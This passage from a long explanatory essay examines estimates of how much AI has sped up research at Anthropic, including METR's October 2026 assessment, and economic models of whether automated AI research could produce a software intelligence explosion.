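Nobody has measured g or σ at Anthropic, but M has to be 8, and that turns out to pin down the uplift quite well:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour g | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use, researchers will move their time to other work, and only a huge coding speedup can explain the eightfold rise. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when M is close to e², or about 7.4, so the narrow range is partly a coincidence. If code output had really risen only fourfold, the uplift would range from 2.14 to 1.87 for the same elasticities, which is still fairly narrow, so the choice of σ is not the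 argument's main weakness.

The share of time spent coding matters more. Kwa sets this share, β, at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. Since the cube root of 8 is 2, the uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time before AI. If it took a quarter, the uplift would be 1.7.

The model also treats every line of code as equally valuable. When Kwa assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this as well lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger, because output per person more than tripled between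 late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

Some of the new code may be barely useful, or researchers may write it because coding with AI is fun. Nate Rush, a coauthor of the 2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it could have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold and the uplift about 1.6.

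The 2025 trial offers a rough check on output counts in general. Developers who could use AI took 19 percent longer to finish their work, but they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, and about a quarter more for each hour they actually worked. Counting only lines would therefore have shown a gain even though the work took longer.

Kwa's estimate may also be too low. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Together, these adjustments make an uplift of 2 plausible, but the eightfold figure is also compatible with an uplift of 1.6 or of more than 3.

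### From one researcher to a whole company

To convert uplift into a research speedup, Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. The exponent is below 1 because research also depends on computing power. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times faster, and an uplift of 3.5 makes it twice as fast.

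Researchers also have to wait for one another. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and that staff now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. An engineer who writes code eight times faster may mostly add to the code waiting for a colleague's review, and a study of that engineer alone would miss the delay.

Kwa notes that in April 2026 Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had sped up its overall AI progress by well under a sustained doubling, with the gains concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. A month earlier, Anthropic's research staff had reported a fourfold uplift from the same model, which by Greenblatt's rule would have made progress 2.1 times faster. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or progress depends less on the speed of researchers than the rule assumes, or the gains were too recent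 to count as sustained.

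## Measuring whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Studies of individual workers cannot show how fast a whole company is progressing. An alternative is to measure how quickly the company's models improve. If the models start improving twice as fast, and greater use of AI is the only thing that changed, then AI has doubled the pace of research. Researchers therefore have to rule out other causes, which is much harder than measuring the pace.

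### A common scale for models of different years

Measuring the pace of AI progress requires a scale that covers both old and new models. A single test is not enough, because current models answer nearly every question correctly on tests from 2023, while current tests are so hard that models from 2023 would get nearly everything wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number.

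The method comes from educational testing. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI describes the version it used for a similar index of mathematical ability. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points better has a 73 percent chance, and one 20 points better has 88 percent. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, since their scores reveal how much harder the new test is. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

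On this scale, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer to a given question by the same factor. "Twice as fast" therefore means that a model gains points twice as quickly. A point may not be worth as much to a research company at 170 as at 130.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. METR staff examined these scores between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduced METR's list of the information it could see, which included past gains in algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

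METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to a passage quoted in Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

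METR's overall judgment also draws on the interviews and internal records. It thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Some accounts instead give a range of 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that this range comes from analyzing the benchmark scores in different ways.

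METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025. If steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in scores, training compute would have had to grow faster to cause the acceleration, and METR had Anthropic's figures to check whether it did. The compute Anthropic uses for experiments and for running AI agents may have grown faster, and could still explain the acceleration.

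Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

Forecasters need that percentage to convert an acceleration into a research speedup. If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it made research about 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025. But staff were already using AI before then. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast in that earlier period, the speedup over a world without AI is almost 1.9. And if new ideas had become harder to find, progress without AI would have slowed, so AI's contribution could be larger than the whole acceleration. A forecaster who uses the full 1.9-fold acceleration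 as the research speedup assumes that these corrections roughly cancel.

### A bend near the end of the line

The estimate depends on about a year of scores, and especially on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate was lower before METR added new unreleased models. The technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, according to Infobae. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced the Mythos family of models, and otherwise kept the same pace.

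dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph to test this. A jump alone did not fit the scores, but a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fit them quite well.

In a short series, a one-time jump is easy to mistake for a change of pace. Anthropic's scores rose by about 29 points a year after the bend in METR's graph, which implies about 15 a year before it. If the pace had stayed at 15 but one unusually large model had added 5 points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise by 22.5 points, or 1.5 times the underlying pace. The difference matters for forecasting because a larger model gives a one-time gain, unless the next is larger still, while faster research keeps moving scores further above the old trend.

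The comparison also depends on Anthropic's earlier pace. METR lists reasons why the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If its normal pace was a third higher than the scores suggest, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Lorica reports that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from other companies. A company catching up with its competitors can speed up without any change in the pace of the field as a whole.

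| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Different ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

All of these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's progress on such tests has probably sped up. The size of the change is much less certain. If AI caused the whole speedup, work that would take humans five years without AI would take about four and a half years at a speedup of 1.1, but less than two at 2.9.

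The index also covers tasks with clear answers. Such tasks are the easiest to train models on by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and a program scores the result. Anthropic may have made much less progress on choosing a research direction, which no program can score quickly. However, METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

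### Evidence the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Outsiders can redraw the graph and dispute the 1.9 figure, as dprkay did, but they have little way to check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

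Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

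Anthropic has a stake in the exact number because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

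METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the threshold has been crossed, and no one has a measurement precise enough for a policy that requires new precautions at exactly 2.

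### Twelvefold productivity and doubled progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported gains much larger than the index shows. Users of the company's most capable internal model reported an average twelvefold gain, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR discounted the polls partly because people answered them with little effort.

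Even if the answers were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling. Suppose staff meant that the work they now do in 100 hours would have taken 1,200 hours by hand. Take a researcher who spends 60 of those 100 hours on tasks that AI speeds up and 40 on tasks where it does not help. To reach 1,200, AI must make the first group of tasks about 19 times faster:

60 × 19.3 + 40 ≈ 1,200

Much of the extra work is worth less than the original work. Under the assumption about value that gave 10^0.6 earlier, total value rises by a factor of 19.3^0.6, or about 6. Doing only the old tasks would take the researcher 43 hours instead of 100, a 2.3-fold speedup.

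Greenblatt's rule of thumb then adjusts for limited computing power. It gives a research speedup of almost 4 when applied directly to 12, 2.7 when applied to the gain in value, and 1.6 when applied to the gain on old tasks. METR's estimate of 2 lies between the last two figures.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The October polls were about the newest assistant, but the figure of 1.9 covers the whole preceding year, and researchers spent most of that year working with weaker assistants.

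### Accelerations with other causes

In public data, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. This matches the factor of 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic, but AI was contributing much less to research in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024.

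A steeper trend line therefore does not show what caused the acceleration. The case that AI caused the latest one depends on what METR saw inside Anthropic. The earlier acceleration strengthens METR's finding in one respect, because its overall judgment uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, when progress was already fast.

For the April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested four measures more formally. It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. Testing the curves on later data guards against choosing one only because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

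Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's main index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Overall, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several accelerating curves fit about as well. These fits may nearly coincide over the observed years and still imply very different futures, so a forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on which one is used.

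The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies may not have trained their models for such conditions, or there may be too little data to detect a change, since the series covers only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that showed acceleration all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers.

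A combined figure can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the total revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose. The best score from any company can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

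Some studies don't use test scores. METR's *Notes* list one from August 2026 in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for signs that discovery had sped up. Discoveries are closer to research than test questions are, but their number also depends on how many people are looking. If twice as many people search for software flaws, they will probably find more, even if AI makes no one any faster.

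In April, METR also classified the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants use the same hardware, so the falling times reflect better algorithms and code. Few other public sources of data isolate software progress this way. But a run takes minutes, while a large company's training run can take months, so AI agents in the contest face little of the waiting that could slow automated research.

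### What companies report about automation

Companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If that work now took no staff time and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. To double the pace, AI would also have to make the other 74 percent about 1.5 times faster. This agrees with Anthropic's staff, who told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

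Other indicators have risen even faster. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In a test where each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Tom's Hardware cautions that these figures are unaudited and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public. The figures also measure performance only on individual tasks. Engineers have already optimized the code behind real training runs, so a model would probably speed it up much less.

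Such tests become less useful as automation advances. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer register improvements, and lowered its confidence in its assessment. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, but that statement is about a goal and doesn't confirm Anthropic's measurements.

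### From assisted to automated research

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess every speedup in their April 2025 forecast. Forecasters now have an observed one, though it is partial and uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what it implies for each step of the feedback loop. If AI labor has already doubled the pace of AI progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot be as severe a limit as some economists believed, though it could become one later. Davidson adds that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration have to explain it some other way, for example by concluding that research effort now produces more progress than they had thought.

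If AI caused a single speedup in progress, that shows AI helps research, but not that the help compounds. If the help does compound, the trend line in scores should keep getting steeper as the models improve, and distinguishing that from a single lasting increase in pace will take more than a year of data.

The doubling also happened while people were still directing the research, so we can't tell from it how fast research would go without them. Suppose two companies both measured a speedup of 2 in October 2026, so a project that used to take 100 days takes 50. At the first company, people spend those 50 days thinking, reviewing and deciding, and AI that took over these tasks could cut the time much further. At the second, they spend the 50 days waiting for training runs to finish, so replacing every researcher would save almost no time.

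## Estimating returns to research effort from past AI progress

Whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation depends on r, the returns to research effort. Economists try to estimate r from how much extra human research effort past improvements took.

Eth and Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The tipping point between slowing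 and accelerating progress is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

### The research equation

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled.
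- dA/dt is how much A improves per unit of time t.
- E is the effective amount of research labor.
- λ says how much additional researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β says how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of progress:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

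If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of software quality (A) halves every time A doubles. To keep that growth rate steady, research labor (E) has to grow fast enough that E^λ rises as fast as A^β. A then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E, and this ratio is r. Economists can therefore estimate r from a period when software quality grew steadily under human research, by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research labor.

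Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that research labor is proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate then becomes

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of A rises with A when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the toy example, λ is 1, and r is about 0.6 when progress fades and 1.7 when it explodes.

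The assumption that E = kA is easy to defend if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, because doubling that efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. But the existing estimates of r use a measure of how efficiently companies train AI systems. More efficient training produces a more capable system, and nobody knows how many extra researchers the added capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A even so, and acknowledge that this is questionable.

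### One growth rate per field

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI. To measure research labor, they counted papers in each field using OpenAlex, a database of publications, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of the papers' authors. For software quality, Ho and Whitfill used earlier estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had fallen.

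Those estimates give one average growth rate per field, with no record of how progress varied from year to year. Ho and Whitfill therefore had to assume steady progress, although they suspect that reasoning models sped it up.

Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1. If the uncertainty in the narrower of these roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, r has about a one in four chance of being below 1 in that field. All three intervals also depend on the assumption that papers are a good measure of research labor.

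Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure for language models, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight, because that is roughly its share of the research budget. This makes total research input grow about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. Dividing the logarithms gives

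r ≈ 1.10 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The estimated r for the same technology is therefore 1.9 or just under 1, depending on whether research input is measured by papers or by one company's resources. Neither estimate accounts for computing power staying fixed, which Ho and Whitfill calculate could cut r to a third.

### Seventeen months, or never

To show what these estimates imply, Chan and colleagues average them across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the one before (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76). They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to double training efficiency.

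For the pace of progress to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, the same calculation gives the opposite result, with each doubling taking 15 percent longer than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 5.2 and the third 5.9. After five doublings, or two and a half years, the pace has fallen by half. Nine doublings take more than six years.

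The 17-month figure is less reliable than the estimate of r behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would become more productive as others were added. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio is still about right. When labor and software quality both grow steadily, every pair of values with the same ratio fits the record equally well.

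But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, which the ratio does not determine:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 44 months |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.15 | never |

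The interval for language models lies wholly above 1 but still allows very different outcomes. If λ is 1, progress would take 11 months to become ten times faster at the top of the interval and almost eight years at the bottom. At the bottom, software would also have to become more than 15 orders of magnitude more efficient in that time. That is close to the most that Forethought thinks is physically possible, so progress might reach its limits before it became much faster.

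The example also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when automation first enlarges the workforce. Eth and Davidson suppose that this jump cuts the doubling time to one month. Even if r is only 0.7, the next doublings then take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. The same improvement would take almost two years at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. An r below 1 therefore rules out progress that keeps accelerating, but it still allows a burst in which years of progress happen in months.

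### Progress that came from more computing power

Researchers do not observe software quality directly, so they usually estimate it by measuring how much models have improved and subtracting the part that growth in computing power explains. This method works only if better software and more computing power contribute independently to the improvement.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier estimate that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, removed recent innovations and measured how much more computing power it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold in small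 models.

Most of the missing progress appears only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the earlier LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. As companies trained larger models, measured software efficiency would have improved steadily even if nobody had invented anything new.

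Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,400-fold when they extrapolated to the computing power of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in their experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Still, the result suggests a serious problem for estimates of r, because gains of this kind would stop in a software-driven explosion unless researchers found new ideas.

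The correction could be large enough to reverse the conclusion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's results as showing that training efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. The more common estimate is threefold. If efficiency would grow only 1.5-fold a year with computing power held fixed, r for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.7.

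However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were looking for them. A company that expected its computing power to double every few months had little reason to look for ways to improve small models. If computing power stopped growing, automated researchers might look for those improvements and find many. The historical record can't show how many, because leading companies have not needed to look for them.

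Another correction raises r. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If the models needed less computing power than outsiders thought, better software must account for more of their improvement. The error affects r only if it has changed over time, because r depends only on growth. Suppose outsiders' estimate was correct two years ago and is now twice the true figure. If they measure software efficiency as tripling each year, it has actually grown about 4.2-fold a year, and r is almost a third higher than they think.

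Kaplan's statement mainly affects new estimates, since most of the data behind the existing ones are older. Cunningham and colleagues had already listed as a weakness the lack of reliable figures on training compute since 2024. Kaplan also wrote that recent gains in capability came mostly from better algorithms, but that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies could have used a lot of computing power on experiments to find those algorithms.

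### Missing progress and miscounted researchers

Most estimates of r cover only pretraining, the initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out gains from better tools and from post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning used to build reasoning models. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance on particular tasks as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would.

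Including this progress makes a big difference. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort grew threefold a year, which gives these values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, common estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
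| All training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Growth in effort is the same in every row, so the whole range comes from disagreement about how fast software has improved.

Counting researchers is just as difficult. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which language models use but which owe much to computer vision research. A count based on language papers would leave out the people who developed the technique, while a count based on all AI papers would include many people whose work had nothing to do with language models.

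Ho and Whitfill think that broadening the OpenAI measure to include academic research would raise r. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so the same progress would have taken less growth in effort. But academics' ideas might not work at the scale of the largest models, in which case leaving them out is right. Paper counts could also be off in either direction if the average paper became more or less useful over time.

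Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software, which include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They think counting post-training and faster ways of running models could raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed.

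Each of these adjustments is a judgment, and a factor of two is enough to move most of the estimates across the threshold. Eth and Davidson's final range is symmetrical around 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it barely favors either outcome. They still think an explosion is at least fairly likely if hardware stays fixed, but they say nobody can be confident either way.

### How strong the loop is now

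The estimates so far describe research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself today, when AI does only part of the work. They multiply three quantities:

(software gain from more research effort) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI improvement from better software)

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The loop sustains itself if their product is above 1.

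Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so they set the first quantity, which is the same as r, to 1. They measure AI improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and infer from how scores have risen with computing power that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

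To estimate how much each additional point helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around February 2025 showed no clear gain from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, particularly since they think the fourfold figure is too high.

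The same arithmetic shows how much depends on that figure:

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.0 |

The values of 1.4 and 2 come from METR's survey of technical workers. The value of 12 comes from the October polls at Anthropic, which were about a model more capable than Opus 4.8. All three are uplift figures, and uplift is usually larger than the gain in research effort.

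The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the loop was getting stronger. Suppose the first 12 points doubled researchers' output and the last 4 doubled it again. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last 4 points would have raised output by 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

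The technology writer Ramez Naam is more skeptical that AI would set off an intelligence explosion, even if it did all the research. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the table's scale, compared with 0.56 for a fourfold gain.

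*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, reports that Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. That argument has since weakened, because METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. But a doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself. If AI had doubled research effort over those 16 points, the loop would still be less than a third as strong as it needs to be.

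The same post describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it implies only that β is above zero. In Chan's 17-month example, β is 1.01 and progress still explodes because λ is larger.

Cunningham's estimate is compatible with Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2, because the estimate describes the present loop, in which people still do much of the research, while the range is for a future in which AI does all of it. The loop could be too weak to run away today but strong enough after full automation. Naam disagrees with Eth and Davidson more directly, expecting diminishing returns to persist even when AI does all the research and doubting that the loop could run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

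### More copies, smarter systems and the time between them

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that equations like Chan's describe an explosion in efficiency or labor. They model how many researchers the hardware can run, but leave out the effect of those researchers becoming smarter. Since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, Ord thinks the model may be something of a lower bound.

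The models could also overestimate how much extra copies of an AI researcher would help. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents mostly helps to solve many problems faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. METR saw something similar when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements for longer. If AI agents duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ for automated research is lower than the record of human research suggests.

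Automation may also speed up only some kinds of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computing costs come from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same at the start, making one a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, even if r looked high while it was accelerating.

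Ord also questions the form of the equation. Because it raises A to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. (Ord calls this power r. It equals 1 + λ − β in Chan's notation, and the threshold is still 1.) In Chan's example, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31. If every doubling instead added a fixed amount to the growth rate, progress would accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Ho and Whitfill's data cannot distinguish these two patterns because they contain only one average growth rate for each field.

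Nobody expects infinite progress, and r has to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches physical limits, but the choice of equation affects forecasts well before that point. Ord focuses on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Progress can approach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. By the ninth doubling in Chan's example, software quality doubles in about two weeks, while a training run today can take three months.

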